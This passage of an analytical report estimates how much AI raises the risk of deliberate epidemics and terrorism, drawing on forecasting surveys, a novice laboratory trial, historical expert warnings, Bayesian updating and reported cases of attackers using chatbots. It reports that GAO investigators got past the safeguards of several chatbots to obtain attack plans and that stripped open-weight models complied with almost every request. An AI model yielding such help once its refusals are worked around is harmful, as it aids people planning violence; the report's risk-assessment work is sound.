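Righetti's figure of $100 billion a year for the added harm rests on a rise of 12,000 in expected deaths, from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These totals appear to be medians of the simulated results, which makes them too low for this purpose. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths already gives 3,750, not 2,000. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(spread) / 3.29

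With Righetti's intervals for deaths, the means would be about 8,000 and 58,000, a difference of 50,000 deaths, valued at more than $400 billion. A decision based on expected harm should use the mean because it accounts for the unlikely but very large epidemics that the decision is partly meant to prevent.

The choice matters when comparing the result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Righetti's summary gives the threshold as $100 billion, which the median estimate just reaches. But Righetti later quotes the definition as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". The estimate of 12,000 deaths meets the first condition but not the second, both because $100 billion is too little and because it is a value placed on lives, not economic damage.

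OpenAI's definition describes the severity of a single event rather than an average, and it doesn't state a probability. Any epidemic in Righetti's model would meet it, since the smallest kills 10,000 people. These epidemics would also meet the much lower thresholds in California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Anterola and colleagues. The model does not determine whether a yearly chance of about 1% is acceptable.

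Righetti estimates the harm in the AI scenario at $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. Some decisions are the same throughout this hundredfold range. The costs and effects in this table are invented.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of harm removed | Worthwhile at $10 billion? | At $100 billion? | At $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted safeguards on a few models | $100 million | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
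| Strict checks on all users | $5 billion | 30% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawing the models entirely | $300 billion | 100% | No | No | Yes |

Cheap and reasonably effective safeguards are justified at every point in the range, so a developer has no reason to wait for a better estimate before adopting them. Righetti likewise favours targeted measures that keep most of AI's benefits for science and medicine. Withdrawal makes sense only near the top of the range, so anyone who proposes it needs either better evidence that the risk is that high or an argument that does not depend on this threat alone.

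In a similar case from cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm. Their inputs are mostly their own judgements, and the estimate of existing cybercrime on which they base them ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But the added harm exceeds their $1 billion benchmark across that range, and would even if their central figure were 60 times too high. Their conclusion about restricted access for vetted users is much less certain. To stay under the benchmark, the restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows, and nobody has shown that existing restrictions do this.

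Comparisons between risks are often more reliable than estimates of the total risk. A developer choosing between two equally expensive safeguards against the same group of attackers does not need to know how many attackers there are, because that number affects both options equally. An insurer setting a premium does need to know, and if the estimated risk spans a hundredfold range, the premium does too.

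## Comparing superforecasters with domain experts

An analyst who has built an estimate factor by factor, as Righetti did, can compare it with informed people's direct estimates of the total. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate forecasts, which most domain experts lack, but most know little virology. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises research finding that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field, that the pooled forecasts of a crowd often beat theirs, and that superforecasters beat the crowd. But skill in forecasting one subject does not always carry over to another.

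In three studies, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts about biological risk. Each study defined the event differently, so comparing the groups within a study is safer than comparing figures across studies.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with others from their own group, and then debated them in mixed teams. They could revise their answers at each stage. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) calls the results the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, partly because participants typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts and competed for accuracy prizes.

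Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, and Williams reports that eight of those were graduate students. The table gives the median for each group.

| Question | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Non-engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity, by 2100 | 3.6% | 8.1% |
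| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Number of non-state attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, by 2050 | 1 | 2 |
| Number of non-state attacks with at least 100,000 deaths, by 2050 | 0.038 | 0 |

The gap between domain experts and superforecasters on engineered pathogens grows with the severity of the event. The experts' probability is about 2.6 times the superforecasters' for an engineered pathogen killing 1% of humanity by 2100, and 100 times for one causing human extinction by then. The extinction estimates come from a post-tournament survey that only seven of the biological risk experts completed, so one or two people could have moved the expert median a lot.

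The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was zero attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050, for both states and non-state actors. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by the same date. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes, or that some had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. A laboratory leak of an engineered pathogen would also count toward the 8%. Most of the questions about biological risk were optional, so different experts may have answered different ones.

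### The 2025 survey and its safeguards

In 2025 the institute recruited a broader group of 46 experts, including heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity researchers at think tanks. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Together with 22 top generalist forecasters, they estimated the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, both as things stood and in 13 scenarios about what AI could do by early 2026. (The Forecasting Research Institute lists Righetti among the survey's authors, so the survey and Righetti's model are not wholly separate sources.)

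The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some of the other AI capabilities raised the estimate by similar amounts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the generalists' results were similar to the experts'.

A forecaster who gave both of those figures must also have thought the capability unlikely. If p is the chance that AI passes the test by early 2026, and r is the risk if it does not, then

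0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r cannot be negative, p can be at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

By their own reasoning, these forecasters should then have raised their estimates to about 1.5%. The 2026 survey provides a loose check, because its respondents also forecast the risk for 2028, after o3's result. Their initial median was again 0.3%. However, they were a different sample judging a slightly different event, and some may not have known about the result. People who imagine AI passing a hard test may also imagine much else changing with it, and then react less when a model passes and daily life goes on as before. If so, conditional forecasts like the 1.5% exaggerate the effect of the capability itself.

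The survey also covered safeguards. In one scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The experts then assumed two further measures:

- Developers have to keep the most capable models closed, so that nobody can download them, and to protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.
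- Major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

With both measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%. They removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points AI had added, or about 89%. When the experts assumed that AI helped only 10% of non-experts, the measures again brought the risk close to the original figure.

This is one of the more encouraging results in the field, but it depends on governments and companies carrying out both measures thoroughly. A single comparable model that anyone can download would undo much of the benefit. The comparison with 0.3% also slightly understates AI's remaining contribution, which is probably more than 0.1 percentage points, because mandatory DNA screening would also reduce the risk from people who don't use AI.

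### Predicting the laboratory trial

For the 2026 survey, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial of novices. The table shows the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | With AI | With AI, as a multiple of internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
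| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group expected too many successes and too much help from AI, but the superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates.

The superforecasters' lead may be luck, because the groups were so small. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the experts, on both forecasts. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The virologists' forecast for the AI group came closest to significance (p = 0.065). For superforecasters against experts, the p-values were 0.24 with AI and 0.73 without. The researchers also repeatedly resampled the answers, and in more than 75% of the samples the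 superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. They call this ordering robust, which seems too strong because up to a quarter of the samples could have given a different one. Scores on 12 questions about the trial are somewhat better evidence of a lead. The 15 most accurate respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts.

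Which group did best also depends on the quantity the analyst needs. A risk model uses the ratio between the two success rates, and the ratio implied by the virologists' medians was closer to the trial's result than the one implied by the superforecasters'. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, so neither ratio was clearly wrong.

The trial's results surprised respondents but did little to change their views of the overall danger. Of the 65 who took a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate respondents it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small change is reasonable, since novices are only one source of the risk and the trial tested models from mid-2025.

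Respondents expected larger changes if a later trial gave a different result. Their median estimate was 1.3% if half of the participants with AI completed the core tasks, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 experts gave for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, although the two surveys described different achievements. However, respondents expected a repeat of the trial to find a success rate with AI of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

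### Why the groups differ

The tournament only partly supports the usual explanation that superforecasters start from base rates and experts start from how an attack might work. Several teams calculated that the past frequency of epidemics killing over 1% of humanity implied a 20–24% chance of another by 2100. The median forecast for non-engineered pathogens was 8.1% among experts and 3.6% among superforecasters, so the superforecasters had moved further from the historical rate. Teams most often cited progress in medicine and public health as their reason for going lower. Superforecasters may therefore be more generally sceptical of extreme outcomes, whether or not the record supports that scepticism.

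People who work with viruses know which steps are hard and which new tools matter, but their experience can also mislead them. The virologists expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual rate, perhaps because people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how many ways a beginner can get it wrong. Forecasting an attack also requires knowledge of terrorists, which technical expertise doesn't provide.

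The experts' higher estimates may reflect who enters the field and who was recruited as much as what experts know. The institute found some of the tournament's experts through organisations that work on existential risk and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users tend to take such risks seriously. Williams expects these experts to be more worried than, say, people at a global health security conference. Someone who already thinks engineered pandemics are likely has a good reason to make a career of preventing them, so a high estimate may be why they became an expert rather than a result of their expertise. The 2025 survey recruited more widely and found little difference between experts and generalists, as we would expect if selection explained much of the earlier gap. But the questions had also changed, so this is only suggestive.

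Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where predicting little change is often a good strategy. Nobody knows how well their skill at these questions transfers to forecasting risks over several decades, or to a technology that changes quickly.

### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That weakens the case for preferring superforecasters, as Clancy was inclined to do before these results. The choice matters because Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply about 20 times as much yearly mortality risk as the superforecasters', and 140 times as much extinction risk.

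Language models scored much higher than both superforecasters and experts had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated this progress more than experts did. Forecasts for the virology test in the 2025 survey were also too late, by at least five years.

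In the laboratory trial, both groups overestimated how well novices would do, but superforecasters did so by less. A general tendency to expect less change could explain their record in both cases, since it would produce poor forecasts when AI test scores rise sharply and better ones when novices fail in the laboratory. We cannot tell from one trial whether the superforecasters understood novices better or just gave lower numbers.

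Forecasts of when a model will pass a written or computer-based test have mostly been too late, so it makes sense to move them earlier. Forecasts of how much a model will help a beginner in the laboratory were too high the one time anybody checked them on this scale, so it makes sense to lower them. Because one correction raises estimates of AI's abilities and the other reduces them, it would be a mistake to adopt a general rule that forecasters overrate or underrate AI. The laboratory correction should be the smaller of the two, because newer models no longer make several of the errors that misled the trial's participants. If respondents have underestimated that improvement, their forecast of 11% success in 2030 will be too low.

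### Earlier warnings from experts

In the years after September 11, experts also forecast catastrophic terrorism. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in security and weapons proliferation. The 85 who replied included Ashton Carter, a future defence secretary. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains the following estimates.

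| Event | Median, 5 years | Mean, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Mean, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological attack on a major part of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

None of these attacks had happened by 2024, according to Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They judge the group's predictive record to be poor. (The survey defined a major chemical or biological attack only as one that "inflicts numerous fatalities", so a forecaster could argue about what would have counted.)

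A 20% forecast gives an 80% chance that nothing happens, so a quiet decade does not refute it. The four estimates together are harder to defend, because Lugar put the combined risk of any such attack at as much as 70% over ten years, leaving a 30% chance of none. A sceptic who had put the combined risk at 10% would have given a quiet decade a 90% chance, three times as high. The record is therefore moderate evidence against the experts' view, and stronger evidence against the four people who put the chance of a major biological attack within ten years at 97% or more.

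The choice of respondents probably raised the numbers here as well. Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued. Of the 84 who answered a question about their own country's spending on preventing proliferation, 66 thought it too low and nobody thought it too high. Lugar said that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most later documents citing it left out this caution.

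Experts disagreed in this period. When a US commission repeated in January 2010 that a bioterrorist attack was highly likely within four years, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a dissent in *Biological Threats* (2010). People tend to remember the alarming forecasts, so experts as a whole may have a worse reputation than they deserve. Some warnings may also have prompted precautions that kept them from coming true, though nobody can say how many.

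Peter Bergen's review of these years in CTC Sentinel (2026) describes how the anthrax letters and al-Qaeda's contact with a Pakistani nuclear scientist shaped the Bush administration's thinking. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit, and the administration went to war in Iraq partly over weapons that Saddam Hussein did not have. Islamic State once controlled more people than live in New York City and drew 40,000 recruits from abroad, yet it produced only weak chemical weapons. Bergen also compares Bruce Ivins, a leading weapons researcher, with the gunman who killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins, with no training from a terrorist group.

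Bergen nonetheless takes the AI risk seriously, partly because the warnings now come from the leaders of AI companies and not from politicians. This is weak support, because Lugar's respondents were also specialists, many of whom had spent their careers on these weapons. His evidence about terrorists' use of AI is better. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, spoke to 27 people who had left the Nigerian group Boko Haram, and reported in July 2026 that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about such weapons, and 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available. The test does not show whether a person could use that information.

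*The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same anniversary, arguing that alarm about technological threats in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism and that alarm about AI is repeating the mistake. The argument is more about attention than probability, since a government could agree that the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3% and still neglect the shootings and vehicle attacks that kill people every year.

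### Pooling the answers

In the 2026 survey, the middle half of the initial outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median was 0.3%, and it would be the same whether the highest answers were 2% or 50%. Typing errors and careless answers therefore have little effect on the median, but it also does not reflect the views of a minority who think the danger is far greater.

The mean gives those people a great deal of weight. If the answers above the median followed a lognormal curve through the reported figures, the mean would be about 1.4%, nearly five times the median. Using the mean instead of the median would therefore change the estimate more than the trial's results did.

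Whether to use the median or the mean depends on why people disagree. If they have roughly the same information and differ mainly because tiny probabilities are hard to judge, the median is better. If they hold different views of how the world works, and the analyst thinks each of them equally likely to be right, the expected harm depends on the mean. The Lugar survey shows a common problem with means. Booker and colleagues found far more answers at 50–59% than in the ranges on either side, which suggests that many people wrote 50%. Some of them may have meant only that they did not know, but their answers raise the mean as much as carefully reasoned answers of 50% would.

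Medians can also mislead. The Lugar medians for a chemical attack are 15% over both five and ten years, which would mean the second five years carried no risk. The means rise from 20.1% over five years to 30.5% over ten.

A compromise is the geometric mean:

pooled estimate = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the answers, so the step from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as the step from 0.1% to 1%. It suits answers that span orders of magnitude, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero. An analyst can avoid that by asking anyone who answers zero for the smallest nonzero probability they would defend.

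No formula for combining forecasts helps much when people fall into two camps. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The simple average is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.5%, but neither describes what either camp believes. It is better to report both groups' figures and check whether the decision would be the same under each. If it would not, the next step is to look, as that project did, for questions that will resolve soon and on which the camps expect different answers.

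Conditional questions make such disagreements easier to locate. Besides the total risk, an analyst can ask how likely a capability is by a given date and how high the risk would be with and without it. Two people who both put the total risk at 0.3% may turn out to disagree about AI's progress, its effect on attackers, or both. The analyst should combine each person's answers into a total before pooling across people, because combining the median answers may give a total that nobody believes. The analyst should also show respondents any contradictions in their answers and let them revise.

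The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of average. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. People who saw examples of the odds of rare events gave much lower answers. The examples may have helped them think about small numbers, or simply pulled their answers towards the odds shown. Either way, experts and superforecasters need to see the same question and examples, or the analyst may mistake a wording effect for a difference between the groups.

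Booker and colleagues recommend asking for a range and for the reasoning behind it, which the Lugar survey mostly did not do. Ranges are useful only if an analyst later checks how often they contained the truth, since a range from 0% to 100% is never wrong. The analyst can use the reasons immediately to see who misread the question and who is repeating somebody else's argument. In the 2026 survey, forecasts moved much closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's answers. Some of that agreement came from new evidence and some may have come from copying, so an analyst should keep the answers people gave before they saw anyone else's.

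## Revising the estimate as new evidence arrives

As far as anyone knows, nobody has started an epidemic on purpose in the four years or so since chatbots became widely available. This is hardly any evidence about how much AI has raised the risk. Righetti's model gives a yearly chance of 0.15% without AI assistance and 1.05% with strong assistance, so the likelihood ratio for four quiet years is

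(1 − 0.0105)⁴ / (1 − 0.0015)⁴ ≈ 0.959 / 0.994 ≈ 0.96

An analyst who gave the higher figure a 30% chance of being right would now give it 29%, and the overall estimate would fall from 0.42% a year to 0.41%. Halving the odds that the higher figure is right would take about 77 quiet years, whereas a single epidemic would multiply them by seven. Even multiplying the odds by 0.96 is probably too strong an update, because attackers may not have had such good assistance for most of the four years.

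### Counting plots instead of catastrophes

Serious plots and attempts to acquire materials are much more common than epidemics, so a change in their frequency shows up sooner. If an event happens k times in t years, the likelihood ratio between a yearly rate of a and a yearly rate of b is

(a / b)^k × e^(−(a − b) × t)

In Righetti's model, strong AI assistance raises the number of serious attempts from about 2.6 a year to 5.2. Suppose only one attempt in six becomes known. Four years without a known attempt would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.18, which would lower the analyst's estimate from 30% to 7%.

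The number of attempts mainly reflects how many people are trying. To find out whether AI has made them more capable, an analyst has to look at how far each plot got. One amateur who produced a working chemical or biological agent would be stronger evidence of increased capability than ten who asked a chatbot about making one.

The count should also include plots that didn't involve AI, since otherwise the analyst can't tell whether AI led to additional plots or was only used in ones that would have happened anyway. In September 2026 Canadian police arrested a 24-year-old in Quebec City over an alleged plan for a chemical attack on behalf of Islamic State (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec City man accused of planning a chemical attack to benefit*). If the allegation is true, the case belongs in a count of chemical plots whether or not the man used a chatbot.

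*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found the terrorist threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". This is some evidence against a large effect of AI on terrorism in general, but most of the reports date from 2025, before the current models were released.

### Attackers who used AI

The count of at least eleven AI-related plots comes from the ICCT review of October 2026, which left out propaganda and looked at how chatbots featured in preparations for violence. Some of these plots would appear in the count even if AI were useless to attackers. If half of all plotters habitually used chatbots, 22 plots would be enough to produce eleven AI-related ones.

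One of the best-known cases of an attacker using AI is the Tesla Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025. ASIS reports that the attacker used ChatGPT beforehand to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. He was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably had other ways to learn what he needed. He was the only person who died.

In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program, but prosecutors charged a second man with sending him chemicals. The explosion more clearly depended on the chemicals than on the chatbot. The man chose a bomb even though he believed it would be better if life ended, a belief Righetti lists among the possible motives for starting an epidemic.

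With simpler weapons, it is harder to see what technical help AI could have given. According to ASIS, a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Nobody needs technical advice to use a knife, although the conversations may have kept the attacker committed to the plan. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager on 21 August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack with some use of AI. They had not yet laid charges when Global News published *Montreal youth accused of using AI to plot school attack*. Rowe (2026), in *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI*, reports that the police acted on intelligence from the FBI. The public allegation doesn't specify what the AI contributed.

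The closest case to a biological attack is a ricin plot that Indian police broke up in November 2025. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, describes a doctor in Hyderabad who worked with two accomplices under the direction of an Islamic State handler. He did his research with ordinary search engines and at least one chatbot, and had not isolated any ricin when the police intervened. Alexe also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. A man with medical training, accomplices and a chatbot had got no further than many earlier plotters, which is mild evidence against chatbots having a large effect, though he might have got further with more time.

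An explosion in New Delhi that month did kill people. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls AI's role in attacks of this kind "pivotal" because the AI supplied information. A library book can also supply information, so calling AI's role pivotal requires evidence that the attackers could not easily have found the same information elsewhere.

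Some of the best evidence that AI changed what attackers did comes from Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram and its rival faction. The Decoder describes one case in which fighters used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film to cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. They then captured the base they were targeting, according to the newsletter dexteringram. Former members can explain what they had tried before and why they turned to AI, which is rarely clear from a chat log, but they may exaggerate or misremember.

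In December, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) described AI as part of one armed group's combat and day-to-day operations. Some of Juelich's sources said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI has remained conventional. An analyst should probably raise the estimate of how readily organised groups adopt AI, and change the estimate of what AI can do for a biological programme much less.

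### What AI companies see

AI companies can observe people whom the police never notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models for biological research that could also serve weapons development. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

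The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but safeguards restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help limited and mainly clerical. In another case, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The applicants described access to high-containment facilities, so they already had much of what a lone actor lacks.

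Some press coverage claimed more than Anthropic did. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the scientists had used the models to develop biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber may be right about some of them, since scientists in a secret state programme do not always know its purpose. But adding the five cases to a count of lone-actor attempts would be a serious mistake.

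Anthropic also chose its most notable cases. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A rocket programme in northern Yemen is better evidence that AI can replace scarce specialists. The group used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software, and when a test firing apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Aum Shinrikyo had no comparable help in diagnosing its biological failures. However, writing guidance software is computer work, where trials have found that AI helps most, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

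### Access to help, and help that leaves no trace

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested how easily a determined user can get help with an attack from AI chatbots. For its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, investigators obtained feasible plans for conventional attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded in every case, but the investigators got past them. An analyst should therefore not assume that refusals alone will stop most people who keep trying.

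The test examined access rather than uplift, since GAO describes no comparison group without AI and nobody carried out the plans. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That could matter if, as Righetti estimates, most would-be attackers give up within a few months. The plans involved bombs and attacks on the power grid, so the results may not carry over to biological weapons, for which several developers have stricter safeguards. Google and OpenAI pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, according to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026).

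A second GAO study may be more useful for estimating risk. In a March 2026 letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), lawmakers asked GAO what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorism. GAO accepted the request but was still waiting for staff to become available when MeriTalk reported on it.

Results from safety tests can be hard to compare over time. In July, Tech Against Terrorism found that 32% of more than 2,300 requests to 27 models produced usable help, according to DW. In October, it found that three in five of more than 130 models failed its test, but a model could fail by giving one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The July figure is a share of requests and the October figure is a share of models, so they don't show that models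 became less safe.

Investigators and reporters now look for chatbot use, and chat logs often provide a record of it. Twenty years ago, few people counted the plots that involved search engines. The number of known AI-related plots would therefore have risen even if AI had not helped any of the plotters.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, create the opposite problem because their use leaves no company log. Tech Against Terrorism found that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. Company records have gaps even for closed models. After Anthropic banned a platform that resold model access to virologists, the operator returned within days and later redirected sensitive biology requests to other companies' models.

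The plotters who are most careful to avoid detection have the most reason to use a private model, and may also be the most competent. An estimate based on known cases could therefore overstate how many plots AI has affected while missing the ones in which it helped most.

### What should change the estimate

| Observation | Effect on the estimated risk | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained person makes a working biological agent with AI's help | Large increase | Whether a skilled person also helped |
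| A new laboratory trial finds that current models make novices several times as likely to succeed | Increase | Whether the trial covers the hardest steps |
| Known biological plots become more common | Increase | Whether police have become better at finding them |
| An open-weight model matches the best closed models at biology | Increase | Whether it helps novices as well as scoring highly |
| Plotters with good AI assistance keep failing at the same step | Decrease | Whether successful plotters would be as visible |
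| Major economies enforce DNA-order screening | Decrease | Whether small suppliers comply |
| Another year passes without an epidemic | Almost none | – |

As an example of the third row, suppose that biological plots by individuals have come to light 1.5 times a year, roughly the average in START's database. Over the next two years, an analyst would expect three such plots if AI has no effect and six if strong assistance doubles the number of attempts. Seven come to light. The likelihood ratio is

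2⁷ × e^(−3) ≈ 6.4

The analyst's probability that the strong-assistance scenario is right rises from 30% to 73%, and the estimated yearly risk of an epidemic nearly doubles, from 0.42% to 0.81%.

Now suppose there is also a 50% chance, with or without an effect from AI, that chat logs have doubled the share of plots that police discover. The expected number of known plots is then three or six if AI has no effect, and six or twelve if it has. Using the Poisson probabilities of seeing exactly seven, the likelihood ratio becomes

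(0.138 + 0.044) / (0.022 + 0.138) ≈ 1.1

The estimate now rises only to about 0.45%. The analyst could recover some of the lost information by counting only plots that police discovered through informants or public tips, since better chat logs would have had little effect on that count.
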